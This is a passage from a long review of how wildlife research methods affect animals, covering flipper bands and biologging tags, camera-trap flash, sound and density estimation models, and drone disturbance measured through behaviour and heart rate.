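To test this, Saraux and colleagues followed 100 king penguins on Possession Island, in the Crozet archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, from 1998 to 2008. They picked the birds at random and banded every second one. An automatic system identified all 100 electronically as they passed between the colony and the sea, so the team could follow the 50 unbanded birds as closely as the banded ones.

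| Measure | Unbanded | Banded |
|---|---|---|
| Still present after ten years | 36% | 20% |
| Still present after the first 4.5 years | 62% | 32% |
| Of those, still present at the end | 57% | 60% |
| Birds attempting to breed in a season* | 95% | 87% |
| Breeding attempts that succeeded* | 44% | 32% |
| Average foraging trip* | 11.6 days | 12.7 days |
| Chicks produced over the decade | 80 | 47 |

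*Birds that had not bred, or had failed, the season before and so could arrive early.

The paper's abstract gives survival as "16% lower" in banded birds, and other authors repeat the figure. The difference is actually 16 percentage points, since 36% of unbanded birds survived and 20% of banded birds did. Relative to unbanded birds, survival was 44% lower. The abstract also gives a 39% loss of chicks, but the totals of 80 and 47 give a loss of 41%.

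The gap in survival opened during the first four and a half years and then stopped growing. Saraux and colleagues suspect that the bands killed the weaker birds first and left a group of unusually strong ones, because penguins that died in the early years had bred less successfully than those that lived. Adaptation to the bands is a less likely explanation, since banded birds were still arriving late to breed in the second half of the study.

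A short study could have missed most of the bands' effect on the penguins, even if its results were accurate for the seasons it covered. In 2007 so many birds failed to breed that the banded and unbanded groups looked alike, and in the good years from 2004 to 2006 the banded birds seem to have found enough food to make up for the drag. The difference was clearest in middling years.

The experiment covered one colony, and the team counted a bird as lost when it stopped turning up. Seabirds that breed badly are more likely to move elsewhere, so some of the missing banded penguins may have left rather than died. The true survival gap could then be smaller than measured, but birds moving away would not explain the late arrivals, longer trips or failed breeding attempts.

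### Results pooled across many studies

King penguins may be an extreme case, since a flipper is one of the worst places to attach a tag to a penguin. To estimate the effects of tags more generally, researchers pool many studies in a meta-analysis. They convert each comparison of tagged and untagged animals into an effect size, a measure of the difference on a common scale, and then average the effect sizes.

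*Meta-analysis of transmitter effects on avian behaviour and ecology* (Barron, Brawn and Weatherhead, 2010) combined 84 studies of birds and found that devices did harm overall. *Capturing vocal communication in a free-living corvid* (Baglione, Canestrari and colleagues, 2025) summarises the harm as changed behaviour, higher energy use or poorer breeding. Barron and colleagues found no evidence that heavier devices had proportionally greater effects. This is a problem for any rule based on mass, though it may partly reflect that most teams stay near the same limit. If nearly every tag in the data weighs a few per cent of the bird, an effect of mass would be hard to detect.

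A larger analysis by Bodey, Cleasby and colleagues (2018), *A phylogenetically controlled meta-analysis of biologging device effects on birds*, used more than 450 effect sizes from 214 studies and accounted for the tendency of closely related species to respond alike. Tagging reduced survival, breeding success and parental care. Bodey and colleagues excluded many other studies for reporting too little data.

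Small birds look less affected. In *Weak effects of geolocators on small birds*, Brlík, Koleček and colleagues (2019) examined loggers that record daylight, which researchers use to work out roughly where a bird has been. The team looked for unpublished studies as well as published ones, because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Overall, the effects were weak in the 74 published and 48 unpublished studies they found, which covered more than 7,800 tagged birds and 17,800 controls.

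A weak average effect across that many birds deserves some trust, but it can hide a species that does badly. In *Effect of Geolocators on Migration and Subsequent Breeding Performance*, 25% of nests succeeded among northern wheatears that had worn a geolocator for a year, against 78% among birds that researchers had trapped but not tagged. The tagged group had only 12 nests, and predators took most of those that failed, so chance could have played a large part, although the same birds had bred better before they were tagged.

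Payne and colleagues collected 202 studies from 1995 to 2025 that examined the effects of tags on animals that walk, swim or fly, and 62% reported an effect. Among studies of more than one species, 84% reported an effect, perhaps because these studies included more animals and could detect smaller differences.

The 62% is the share of reviewed studies that found any effect from tags, not the share of tagged animals that suffer or of tagging projects that cause harm. The team found papers by following citations, and says that its search was not systematic. It recorded each study as a yes or a no, so a slight rise in a stress hormone counts the same as a death. Researchers who publish on tag effects may also have studied them because they suspected a problem. But a study with few animals can easily miss a real effect and be recorded as a no.

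The review is more useful for the variety of effects it collects. Guillemots and their relatives had raised stress hormones after carrying a device for a year, but not after a short deployment. Homing pigeons lost as much weight in 25 days as their tags weighed. The light from flash cameras may even have helped the Antarctic fur seals carrying them to find prey.

### Studies that found little or no effect

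Several careful studies have found much less harm than the penguin experiment did. One of the longest drew on 26 years of monitoring nesting sea turtles on Alagadi beach in Northern Cyprus. In *The effect of biologging systems on reproduction, growth and survival*, Omeyer, Fuller and colleagues (2019) compared females that had carried devices with females that had not, and the same turtles before and after tagging. The team had tagged 51 green turtles and 50 loggerheads between 1997 and 2017. It found no significant harm to survival, growth or breeding in either species.

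Carrion crows in northern Spain also coped fairly well. Baglione and colleagues attached a sound and movement recorder to the tail feathers with a piece of rubber balloon, which broke down and let the device drop off within a few weeks. The recorder and its transmitter weighed 2.8% as much as the average crow, or 4% with the wing tags and ring. In 825 hours of video from 22 family groups, tagged crows fed their chicks 0.61 fewer times an hour than untagged ones. Groups with a tagged member raised 0.13 fewer chicks.

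The team calls both effects very small. The estimates are uncertain because the feeding comparison used 43 tagged birds and only 14 untagged ones. But when researchers had temporarily given crows in the same population a heavier burden, raising the load on their wings by 11.3%, feeding fell by 29.3% and some birds stopped feeding chicks altogether. So the method could have shown a large effect if there had been one.

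It is harder to say whether tags harm Manx shearwaters, seabirds that take turns incubating the egg while their partner feeds at sea. In *Short-term behavioural impact contrasts with long-term fitness consequences of biologging*, Gillies, Fayet and colleagues (2020) compared birds that carried only a ring with birds that carried a small light logger, a GPS tag of about 4% of body mass, or both devices.

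Breeding success did not differ significantly between the groups, either that year or the next. In the first year, about 74% of eggs in the untagged group produced a well-grown chick, compared with 80% in the GPS group and 67% in the group with both devices. But birds with a GPS tag stayed at sea for nearly ten days at a time, compared with fewer than five for untagged birds, and birds in the two groups with GPS tags gained 64% less weight per day at sea.

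The tagged bird may have coped with the extra load by living off its reserves. The burden may instead have fallen on its mate, since a longer trip by one parent leaves the other sitting on the egg without food for longer. The pair may also breed less well in a later season, as shearwaters did in another experiment after researchers had made them work harder the season before. Gillies and colleagues found no such delayed effect, but they followed breeding for only one further year, and shearwaters live a long time.

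The tags exceeded the 3% limit, but Gillies and colleagues doubt that lighter ones would have solved the problem. They list cormorants, starlings, seals, turtles and dolphins that were harmed by tags below the limit, and note that harm does not appear to increase linearly with tag mass.

In a study by Robstad and colleagues, beavers with glue-on tags of about 0.8% of their body mass lost an average of around 0.1% of their weight a day, while untagged beavers gained weight. Heavier tags did not increase the loss, and the team could not find its cause. The comparison covered an average of 18 days for tagged beavers and 64 for untagged ones, so if capture itself reduces a beaver's appetite for a week, the untagged animals had much longer to recover.

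### What a comparison can show

Comparing tagged and untagged animals can give a misleading measure of a tag's effect because the two groups often differ before tagging. Teams tag the animals they can catch, and may pick those that look strong enough to survive. In Cyprus, tracked green turtles were on average six centimetres longer than untracked ones. Tracked loggerheads laid more clutches in later seasons than untracked loggerheads. A transmitter is unlikely to make a turtle more fertile, so this difference probably reflects which females the team chose, or which ones kept returning to the beach it monitored. If tagged animals start out healthier, that can hide a moderate tag effect.

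The comparison of turtle breeding also left out every female the team saw only once, so it would have missed any turtle that died because of her tag before she could nest again. Omeyer and colleagues checked survival and return rates separately and found no significant loss, which makes a large effect less likely.

The great tit and penguin experiments both used random assignment, which deals with the problem of selection but doesn't make small samples better at detecting harm. With 50 penguins in each group, a fall in survival from 36% to 20% was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). In a study with a dozen animals in each group, tagging could cut survival by nearly half without producing a significant result.

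Researchers use tags on sharks and seabirds because they can't follow them by eye, which also makes it very hard to see how the animals behave without tags. Gillies and colleagues could weigh untagged shearwaters before and after a trip but couldn't measure how long they flew, so they compared GPS-tagged birds with birds carrying the smaller logger. The birds with the smaller logger spent somewhat more of their day in flight. If that logger also reduced flying, the GPS tag's true effect was larger than this difference. Gillies and colleagues cite a count in which 80% of authors mention the possible effects of their devices, but only 42% of those compare tagged animals with untagged ones.

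Control animals have usually been caught or handled too. The untagged shearwaters had all been handled, and the untagged wheatears had been trapped. Comparing tagged animals with these controls isolates the effect of the device, but it leaves out any stress or injury from capture. A tag can also harm animals that don't carry one. Barron (2013), in *A Test of Radio-transmitter Effects on Parental Investment and Productivity*, found limited evidence that female cardinals brought more food to the nest when their mates wore transmitters. A study that counts only chicks would miss this extra work and make the tag look harmless.

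Payne and colleagues want researchers to use a standard checklist to report the details of every device. This would help later reviewers find effects too small to detect in one study, but it would not supply the missing controls.

A tag effect damages the research as well as the animal. A biologist who tracked shearwaters by GPS alone would conclude that they need ten days at sea to feed, when untagged birds need only five. Anyone using those tracks to decide how much sea to protect around a colony could get the answer wrong.

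The penguin bands may have distorted research on climate change. Banded and unbanded king penguins responded differently to changes in sea temperature, and most of what biologists knew about penguin populations came from banded birds. Saraux and colleagues named a study that used such data to forecast the decline of emperor penguins, and called for biologists to reconsider the whole approach. Their results show that the forecast's data may be biased by an unknown amount, but not that the forecast was wrong. Researchers had banded the birds partly to make such predictions, which the bands made less reliable.

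Le Bohec, Durant and colleagues (2008), in *King penguin population threatened by Southern Ocean warming*, had already measured the effect of climate on unbanded king penguins by putting small electronic tags under their skin. A report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, recommends radio-frequency identification of this kind to avoid the harm done by bands. The tag adds no drag, but an electronic reader has to be close to detect it, and someone still has to catch each penguin once to insert it.

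## Camera traps and what animals notice

Camera traps record animals without anyone having to catch or tag them, so many researchers call the method non-invasive. Many animals still notice the camera, and a few run away. It is a strange object that may smell of people, makes faint noises and lights up at night. How much a survey disturbs animals depends partly on how the researchers plan to count them, because some counting methods need much more detailed pictures than others.

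### From trigger to species label

Camera traps use two kinds of infrared. As Lahoz-Monfort and Magrath explain, animals give off thermal infrared because they are warm. A sensor in the camera detects the change in thermal infrared when a warm body moves across its view, and emits no light itself. At night, many cameras then light the scene with near infrared, which has wavelengths just beyond visible red.

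A triggered camera takes a moment to start recording, and a fast animal may be gone by then. McHenry, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fox on the run*, found that cheaper cameras missed fast-moving predators. According to *Estimating effective survey duration in camera trap distance sampling surveys*, an animal that barely moves may not trigger the sensor. People also trigger the sensor, so a wildlife survey usually photographs some of them.

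Camera traps use three main types of flash. White flash gives sharp colour pictures. Standard infrared flash, at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres, glows red, while "black" infrared flash, at about 940 nanometres, is almost invisible to people. Both infrared types give black-and-white pictures, often grainy or blurred. In *Optimising Camera Traps for Monitoring Small Mammals*, researchers could not clearly identify 33% of the stoat photographs taken with infrared, compared with 5% of those taken with white flash.

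The camera stores each picture on a memory card, which someone usually has to collect. Software such as SpeciesNet, or a team of volunteers, then labels the species. For *Complex Variation in Afrotropical Mammal Communities With Human Impact*, volunteers labelled one-minute videos on the website Chimp&See.

### Telling one animal from another

Some methods of counting animals require knowing which individual was photographed, not only its species. Recognition software first finds the animal in the picture and crops out the background. If the animal has stripes or spots, a program can pick out distinctive points in the coat and look for the same arrangement in a catalogue of known animals. Other programs use a neural network to turn a picture of a coat or face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of known individuals until two pictures of the same animal give similar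 lists. Either kind of program then ranks the most likely matches, and a person usually confirms one or adds a new animal to the catalogue.

Many camera-trap pictures can't be used to identify individual animals. A jaguar's two sides have different spots, so a picture of its left flank can't be matched with one of its right. Paton, in *Shedding light on predator detections*, collected 11,389 records of feral cats in Tasmania and distinguished 259 individuals by their coats. But those individuals accounted for only 43% of the records, because the rest showed black cats or gave too poor a view.

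Spatial capture–recapture depends on these identities. Researchers record which cameras photographed each animal and when. They assume that each animal has a centre of activity and that a camera is less likely to photograph it the farther away that centre is. A common form of this assumption is:

**p = p₀ × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)**

Here p is the chance that a camera photographs the animal on a given night, d is the distance from the camera to the animal's centre, p₀ is the chance at the centre itself, and σ describes how widely the animal ranges. If p₀ is 10% and σ is 1 kilometre, a camera 2 kilometres away has about a 1.4% chance. Researchers estimate σ from animals that appear at more than one camera, so the cameras have to be close enough together to photograph the same animal. They then work out how many animals, including those never photographed, would best explain the records.

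Some species have no natural markings that a camera can pick up, so researchers who need to identify individuals may still have to capture and mark them. Ladd, Meek and Leung (2022) surveyed endangered Eld's deer in Cambodia for *The influence of camera-trap flash type on the behavioural response, detection rate*. They could routinely identify only the adult males, by their antlers, although some females had usable spots. Ear tags or collars would have solved the problem, but the team would have had to handle the deer.

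Researchers can sometimes avoid this by making better use of the pictures they have. *Jaguar Density at the Northeastern Limit of Its Distribution in Mexico* used a version of spatial capture–recapture that includes photographs of unidentified jaguars instead of discarding them. The method still needs some animals with known identities.

### Counting without identities

The random encounter model estimates density without identifying any individual. It treats animals as if they wandered past the cameras by chance, and calculates how many there must be to produce the observed number of encounters:

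**D = (y/t) × π / (v r (2 + θ))**

*Not Just Pictures*, which used the model for wild boar, roe deer and wolves, defines the symbols as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Animals per square kilometre | To be calculated |
| y | Number of encounters | y/t = 0.1 a day |
| t | Total days of camera operation | (as above) |
| v | Distance an animal travels in a day | 2 km |
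| r | Effective reach of the camera | 0.01 km |
| θ | Angle of the camera's view, in radians | 0.7, or about 40 degrees |

The camera covers a wedge of ground. Averaged over all directions of approach, the wedge is r(2 + θ)/π wide, or about 8.6 metres here. An animal walking 2 kilometres a day therefore has the same chance of meeting the camera as if it swept a strip 2 kilometres long and 8.6 metres wide, an area of 0.0172 square kilometres. One photographed encounter every ten days, or 0.1 a day, then gives a density of 0.1 ÷ 0.0172, or about 5.8 animals per square kilometre. A burst of ten pictures of the same passing deer counts as one encounter.

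A park manager who only wants to know how many deer live in a forest may not need to identify each one. The manager can then also use a gentler flash, since a blurred picture is good enough if it shows the species. But cameras often record more than a count requires. *Camera Traps Document Infant Corpse Carrying Behaviour in Multiple Unhabituated Chimpanzee Populations* reports ten cases of chimpanzees carrying dead infants. This raises a question about privacy, namely whether recording an animal without its noticing can wrong it.

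The model's weak point is v, the animals' speed. If the deer in the example walked 4 kilometres a day, the estimate would fall to 2.9 per square kilometre. Researchers often get the speed from GPS collars, so a count that barely disturbs the photographed animals may still depend on someone having caught and tagged others. Borrowing the figure from an earlier study avoids new captures but can distort the estimate. Murphy, Nolan and colleagues (2024), in *Most Random-Encounter-Model Density Estimates in Camera-Based Predator–Prey Studies Are Unreliable*, found that borrowed speeds changed their estimates substantially. Placing cameras where the predator was likely to pass also inflated the estimates for both predator and prey. *Testing the precision and sensitivity of density estimates* is more favourable to the method, describing it as cheaper than spatial capture–recapture and potentially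 accurate, but also warns about speed.

A third method, camera trap distance sampling, doesn't require researchers to identify individual animals or measure their speed. Researchers go through the videos at fixed moments, such as every two seconds, and record how far each visible animal is from the camera. They use the decline in sightings with distance to estimate how many animals the camera missed. The method assumes that animals don't react to the camera, but they often do.

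### The sound and light of a camera

In *Camera Traps Can Be Heard and Seen by Animals*, Meek, Ballard and colleagues (2014) tested the sound of 12 camera models in a room built to absorb echoes. They also tested five models for ultrasound and seven for infrared light. They statistically compared the sound seven models made when taking still photos with the background noise, and only the Cuddeback Capture was clearly louder.

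The paper still concludes that most mammals can hear camera traps. It bases this on a comparison of animals' hearing with the sound of the Reconyx HC600, one of the quietest models, but the tests had not reliably distinguished that sound from the room's background noise. The two people running the tests probably added to that noise, so some of what the paper treats as camera sound may have come from the room.

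The ultrasound results are more convincing. Bat detectors placed in front of the cameras picked up signals from eight of the ten HC600s and all three Cuddebacks, but nothing in the control recordings. Some signals reached 60 kilohertz, far above human hearing but within the range of cats and mice. However, the detectors were only half a metre away, and distance and leaves both weaken sound.

Meek and colleagues found that the wavelength of the infrared flash averaged 828 and 844 nanometres in two Scoutguard camera traps and about 940 in the HC600. Ferrets can see light up to about 870 nanometres, so they could probably see the flash from the two Scoutguard models. One of the researchers could see a faint red glow from the HC600 in complete darkness. They think most nocturnal mammals can see the flash, which is plausible, but they had vision data for only three species.

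### How wild animals react

For *Are we getting the full picture?* (2016), Meek, Ballard and colleagues put 233 unbaited infrared cameras along trails in eastern Australia. In 2,527 encounters with wild dogs, foxes and feral cats, they judged from the animals' posture, gaze and ears whether they had noticed the camera. The animals noticed it in 67% of daytime encounters and 51% of nighttime ones. The flash fires only at night, so during the day they must have noticed something else, such as the box itself.

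In 8% of daytime encounters, the animal turned back without passing the camera. Wild dogs turned back 13% of the time and cats only 2%. One wild dog always kept 20 to 50 metres away from the camera, leaving the trail as its group approached and rejoining it afterwards. The cats were often more curious. One jumped on top of a camera and then sprayed it with scent.

The largest study of apes, *Novelty Response of Wild African Apes to Camera-traps*, covers 43 groups of chimpanzees, bonobos and western gorillas at 14 sites. Kalan, Hohmann and colleagues examined 2,078 videos of what they believed were the apes' first encounters with camera traps. At least one ape looked at the camera in 611 of them, or 29%. *Reactions of Wild Great Apes to Camera-trap Devices* defines fearful behaviour as alarm calls, displays, startling or retreat. Fearful behaviour appeared in 95 videos and curious behaviour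 in 104, with some videos showing both.

Bonobos were the most fearful of the three species. Apes living near long-term research sites looked at the cameras for less time, perhaps because they were used to people and their equipment. Kalan and colleagues suggest giving animals time to get used to cameras before a survey begins. This would improve the data, but it would not prevent the animals' initial fear.

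Looking at a camera is not a sign of suffering, and most of these animals walked on. These encounters were all far milder than a helicopter chase or surgery. But researchers scored only what they could see in the pictures, so they can't rule out that some of the animals that walked on were frightened.

The pictures also leave out any animal that stayed away. Ladd and colleagues point out that a deer might smell a camera and avoid it, or bolt so quickly that the picture shows only part of its body. *Thinking inside and outside the box* calls its cameras non-invasive, citing footage of small mammals feeding normally, but such footage can't show how many others never came near.

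*Rapid systematic literature review* (Nogues, Arends and von Keyserlingk, 2025) examined how ecological studies using camera traps deal with animal welfare. According to Faunalytics' *Are Researchers Considering The Effects Of Camera Traps On Wild Animals?*, only 20 of the studies, or 7.5%, discussed the effects of cameras on welfare in any detail, and four acknowledged that animals had changed their behaviour after a camera detected them.

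### White flash against infrared

White flash has a bad reputation, partly because of a study in Nepal in which the rate of tiger photographs fell by half over five nights. Paton points out that the study had no infrared cameras for comparison. The tigers may have been avoiding the flash, or the decline may have had another cause. Later studies compared white flash and infrared directly.

In Cambodia, Ladd and colleagues randomly assigned 20 white-flash and 31 infrared cameras to sites in the second half of their survey. Of the deer whose behaviour they scored, 78% walked on past a white flash, compared with 97% past an infrared flash and 99% by day, when no flash fired. Only six of 462 deer fled. Neither type of camera detected fewer deer over the following weeks. The behaviour figures also include infrared pictures from the first half of the survey, so the comparison of behaviour was not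 fully randomised.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. One male fled from the same white-flash camera twice, about two weeks apart, and the team did not record him there again. A female with a fawn shied away from an infrared camera but ignored it two days later.

Paton compared 62 white-flash with 62 infrared cameras from an existing network, most of which ran for at least six months. Cats appeared on 14% of days at white-flash cameras and 18% at infrared ones. After allowing for differences between sites, Paton found no significant effect of flash type, and the known individuals returned about equally often to both. The study makes strong avoidance unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the result is compatible with white flash cutting the odds of a visit by as much as 45%, or raising them by a similar amount.

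The type of infrared flash can also affect how animals react. Henrich, Niederlechner and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of camera trap flash type on the behavioural reactions*, set up cameras 900 times in two German forests. Red and roe deer were both more likely to react to standard infrared than to black flash, but neither species appeared significantly less often in the pictures over time. Slow triggers prevented a comparison with white flash. The deer reacted less in the national park, where there was little hunting, so animals that associate people with danger may be more wary of human equipment. The apes, by contrast, had fewer fearful reactions where signs of hunting were more common.

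Other species seem to care less about the type of flash. Dhakal (2025) found that it had no significant effect on whether foxes, badgers and pine martens in Norway noticed the camera.

Black flash is the gentlest choice if a team only needs to identify the species. For Eld's deer there is a real case for white flash, because Ladd and colleagues could identify females in 13% of white-flash detections, compared with 3% of infrared ones. Startling a deer may be acceptable if the alternative is to catch her and tag her ear.

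### How reactions distort a count

Animals that react to a camera can make a population look much larger than it is. Houa, Cappelle and colleagues (2022), in *Animal reactivity to camera traps and its effects on abundance estimate*, used distance sampling at 267 sites across Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire. They estimated the numbers of four species, first from all the usable videos and then from only those in which the animal did not react.

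| Species | Share of observations with a reaction | Estimate from all videos | Estimate without reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell's duiker | 0.1% | 113,604 | 113,468 |
| Jentink's duiker | 33% | 4,007 | 1,389 |
| Pygmy hippopotamus | 53% | 4,361 | 1,255 |
| Western chimpanzee | 16% | 2,012 | 1,236 |

The estimates rose because the animals stopped to stare at the camera or sniff it. An animal that lingers for a minute appears in 30 two-second observations, so the method treats it as evidence of many animals. Animals that avoid the camera lower the estimate. Removing the reactions from the data probably doesn't give an exact answer either, since some of those animals would have walked past anyway. Even so, the uncorrected estimate for the endangered pygmy hippopotamus was more than three times the corrected one. Anyone who relied on it could conclude that the species needs less protection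 than it does.

### Bait, service visits and dens

Bait brings more animals to the camera. *Camera trapping for small mammals* reports that baited cameras recorded more captures than unbaited ones for every small mammal species observed. More visits can shorten a survey, but they also mean that animals are spending time where they otherwise might not. Bait can draw competitors and their predators to the same spot, and shared food can spread disease. A scent lure offers no food but may suggest a rival or a mate that isn't there. Bait and scent lures also violate the random encounter model's assumption that animals meet cameras by chance.

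Researchers can limit some of these effects. In *Landscape heterogeneity, forest structure, and mammalian host diversity shape tick density*, researchers put peanut butter, oats and apple under a grid, where small mammals could smell the food but not eat it. This discouraged the same animals from coming back. In *Take Only Photographs, Leave Only Footprints*, researchers placed cameras only 1 to 1.5 metres from the bait and taped over the infrared flash because it made the pictures too bright. The tape also reduced the light reaching the animals.

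Preparing a camera site can deter animals. Teams often cut the vegetation in front of a camera so that moving leaves don't trigger it. *Comparing Methods of Detecting an Elusive Dasyurid Marsupial* reports only three camera detections of the Julia Creek dunnart, a small threatened marsupial in Queensland. The researchers suggest that dunnarts may have avoided the bare ground, where owls could see them, or the smell of other animals drawn by the bait. The flash may also have startled them.

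People leave their scent when they install a camera. In Taï, animals sniffed branches that the field teams had cut or touched. During the first days after installation, chimpanzees reacted in 18% of videos, and they reacted less often over time. Pygmy hippos reacted in 65% and Jentink's duikers in 70%, and both rates stayed high, so fresh human scent was probably not the only cause.

Each service visit renews the scent and brings people back into the animals' habitat. Ladd's team changed batteries and memory cards twice during each survey block of less than three months. In Tasmania, cameras with alkaline batteries needed a visit every three months, while those with lithium batteries could go five to seven months between visits. Videos fill a memory card faster than photographs, so a team that needs only a species count can make fewer visits by taking photographs.

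Cameras at dens need the most caution. An animal that dislikes a camera on a trail can go round it, as the wild dog did, but a mother with young in a den may have to pass it several times a night. Moving the young exposes them to predators and cold, and they go hungry if she stays away. The team's visits may also leave a scent trail to the entrance. Meek and colleagues' 2014 paper mentions research in which infrared cameras at the nests of ground-nesting birds did not affect predators' behaviour, but this doesn't show how a mother would respond to a camera at her den. A team can lower the risk by installing the camera before the breeding season, using black flash and leaving the memory card in place until the family has gone.

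## Drones and the animals below them

Unlike a camera trap, a drone arrives suddenly, from above, and makes noise while it stays. Most wildlife drones are either multirotors, which hover on several small propellers, or fixed-wing craft, which fly like aeroplanes. Biologists usually judge whether a flight disturbed an animal by watching whether it looked up, moved away or fled. They can miss a good deal of disturbance this way, because some animals stay put while their hearts race.

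### Sound, shape and close approach

Most of a drone's noise comes from its propellers. A two-bladed propeller turning 100 times a second produces a hum at 200 hertz, with overtones at multiples of that. In *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues (2026) recorded two small quadcopters over open savannah in Kenya. The drones produced strong tones below 400 hertz when they hovered, and more of their noise fell between 400 and 800 hertz when they flew forwards.

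Sound from a small source spreads over an ever larger sphere. At twice the distance, the same energy covers four times the area, and the level falls by about 6 decibels (dB). For any two distances:

**drop in level = 20 × log₁₀(farther distance ÷ nearer distance)**

The Kenyan recordings reached about 75 dB at 20 metres. By this formula, the same drone would produce 81 dB at 10 metres and 61 dB at 100 metres, where the animal would receive a hundredth of the sound energy it would at 10 metres. Extra height helps most when the drone is low, since climbing from 10 to 20 metres lowers the level as much as climbing from 50 to 100. Between 20 and 75 metres the formula predicts a drop of about 11 dB, and the team measured 10 to 15 dB. Wind, humidity, plants and terrain also affect how sound travels.

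How well an animal hears a drone depends on the animal's hearing as well as the drone's loudness. Many published noise figures are weighted to match human hearing, which is poor at low frequencies, so they can understate the noise for an animal that hears low sounds well. *Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* (2025), a review by Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues, reports that Asian elephants became disturbed when drones were on average 109 metres up, and attributes this to their low-frequency hearing. Giant anteaters, which hear and see poorly, tolerated much more noise. The review also describes a comparison of seven drone models with the hearing of 20 mammal species, which produced recommended minimum heights of 35 to 120 metres, depending on the species. *Sociability strongly affects the behavioural responses of wild guanacos to drones* cites an estimate that white-tailed deer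 can probably hear a multirotor from about 228 metres.

Background noise can mask the sound of a drone. *Response of colonial Peruvian guano birds to flying UAVs* reports that seabirds at colonies in Peru were about as loud as the drone, and that none reacted when it was more than 50 metres up. Little sound passes from air into water, so most whales and dolphins probably can't hear a drone while they are submerged.

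Birds also react to what they see, probably because many of their predators attack from the air. Waterfowl react most to drones with wings shaped like a bird of prey's. Drones disturb flocks more often when banking, taking off or landing nearby, perhaps because these movements resemble a hawk's swoop. A drone looks larger and sounds louder as it approaches, so researchers can seldom tell whether an animal is reacting to the sight or the sound.

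Some tasks require a drone to fly close to the animal. To collect a whale's breath, the drone has to fly through the spray as the whale exhales. Recognising individual animals or measuring their body condition can also require low flights, even with a zoom lens.

### The bears with heart monitors

In 2015, Mark Ditmer and colleagues at the University of Minnesota published the first experiment to measure a drone's effect on a wild animal's body as well as its behaviour. They studied black bears in north-west Minnesota. According to MPR News' *Minnesota bear research finds drones, wildlife may not fly* (2015), the four bears lived with the noise of farm equipment and traffic. Holland (2015), in *How Drones Are Affecting Wildlife in Surprising Ways*, reports that the researchers flew a small quadcopter near the bears 17 times, at heights of 20 to 43 metres. Each bear had an implanted heart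 monitor, and GPS collars showed whether the bears moved away.

The team reported in a later paper, *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus* (Ditmer, Werden and colleagues, 2019), that the bears' largest increases in heart rate ranged from 47 to 123 beats a minute. In one extreme case, a bear's heart rate rose from 41 beats a minute before the flight to 162. Yet the bears seldom moved away, so an observer on the ground would have recorded many of these flights as harmless. One exception was a mother with at least two cubs, who moved 576 metres within 40 minutes.

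Four bears are too few to show how bears in general respond, and a fast heartbeat may do little harm if it soon slows. Cooke and colleagues describe a study in which the heart rates of captive deer and wild sheep rose when they heard the noise of low-flying jets, but returned to normal within one to three minutes. A short fright probably does a healthy bear little harm, though it may do more if the flights continue for weeks or the bear is living off its fat in a winter den.

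Other species have not shown the same hidden response. *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys* reports on 11 nesting eider ducks whose heartbeats were recorded while a drone surveyed their island from 30 metres up. Across 93 recordings, their heart rates did not change significantly at any distance from the drone, and none of the ducks left her nest. Earlier flights may have accustomed the ducks to drones, and a sample this small could miss a modest effect. Koalas in an enclosure briefly became more alert when a drone flew 15 metres above it, but their heart and breathing rates did not change significantly.

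### Whether animals get used to drones

Ditmer's team next tested whether bears would stop reacting after repeated flights. They flew a quadcopter 15 metres above five captive bears, making five short flights a day, two days a week, for four weeks in spring. They repeated the schedule in autumn, for 80 flights in all.

At first, the drone caused large increases in heart rate, though smaller ones than in the wild bears. The team counted the bears as habituated once the average increase fell to 10 beats a minute or less and stayed there. This happened in the third week, although most individual bears did not reach that level until the fourth. After 118 days without flights, the bears still reacted about as little as they had at the end of spring.

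These bears already lived with visitors and lawnmowers, and wild bears may take longer to habituate or never encounter drones often enough to do so. The five also shared an enclosure, so a calm bear may have reassured the others. The researchers measured only heart rate and warn that frequent flights could have lasting effects on the body that don't show up in heart rate.

Habituation can put an animal at risk. Bears may use traffic noise to judge when a road is dangerous to cross, and Ditmer and colleagues worry that a bear used to one mechanical noise might become less wary of others. Some animals become more sensitive instead, and *Assessing the disturbance potential of small unoccupied aircraft systems (UAS)* mentions seal colonies in the UK where this has happened. So a team that plans to fly every week can't assume the animals will soon ignore the drone.

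### Height, angle and aircraft type

The 2025 review by Afridi and colleagues covers the widest range of animals, but it isn't a meta-analysis. Brisson-Curadeau, Lacombe and colleagues (2025) did one for birds, analysing 149 studies to find out what makes them take flight when a drone approaches. Distance, speed, body size and breeding status all had strong effects.

Drones generally disturb animals more when they fly lower. Adélie penguins reacted to a drone at 50 metres and gentoo penguins at 30. Grey kangaroos rarely fled unless a drone flew at 30 metres or lower. In African reserves, elephants became more watchful at 50 metres and giraffes at 80.

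A drone that comes straight down disturbs animals more than one that approaches from the side. African elephants reacted more to an approach at 90 degrees than at 45, and *Drones as a tool to study and monitor endangered Grey Crowned Cranes* also reported stronger reactions to vertical approaches. In one study, a drone could get within 4 metres of waterfowl without much disturbance, provided it didn't come from directly above. *Unmanned aircraft systems as a new source of disturbance for wildlife* (Mulero-Pázmány, Jenni-Eiermann and colleagues, 2017) found that flights aimed at an animal caused more reactions than flights going back and forth over an area, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

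Advice on which type of drone to use conflicts. Ditmer and colleagues recommend fixed-wing craft where possible because they are quieter. But Mongabay (2024) reports that in the bird meta-analysis, fast craft such as fixed-wing drones caused worse reactions than slower multirotors, probably because birds associate speed with an attacking predator. Both views may be right for the animals they are based on. Grey seals showed no significant reaction to a fixed-wing drone at 75 to 85 metres. A team surveying birds should probably give more weight to the bird studies.

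Flying two drones at once may disturb animals much more than flying one. In Kenya, Afridi's team scored the reactions of zebras from 0, for undisturbed, to 5, for panicked flight. The average was about 1.3 in eight flights with one drone and 3.9 in five flights with two. Two equally loud drones should be only 3 dB louder than one, but the team measured a difference of 5 to 8 dB, possibly because the second drone flew 10 metres lower. The flights with two drones also lasted longer, and the experiment covered only four groups of zebras. The results are a good reason for caution, but they don't show how much of the reaction came from the second drone.

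### Species and breeding state

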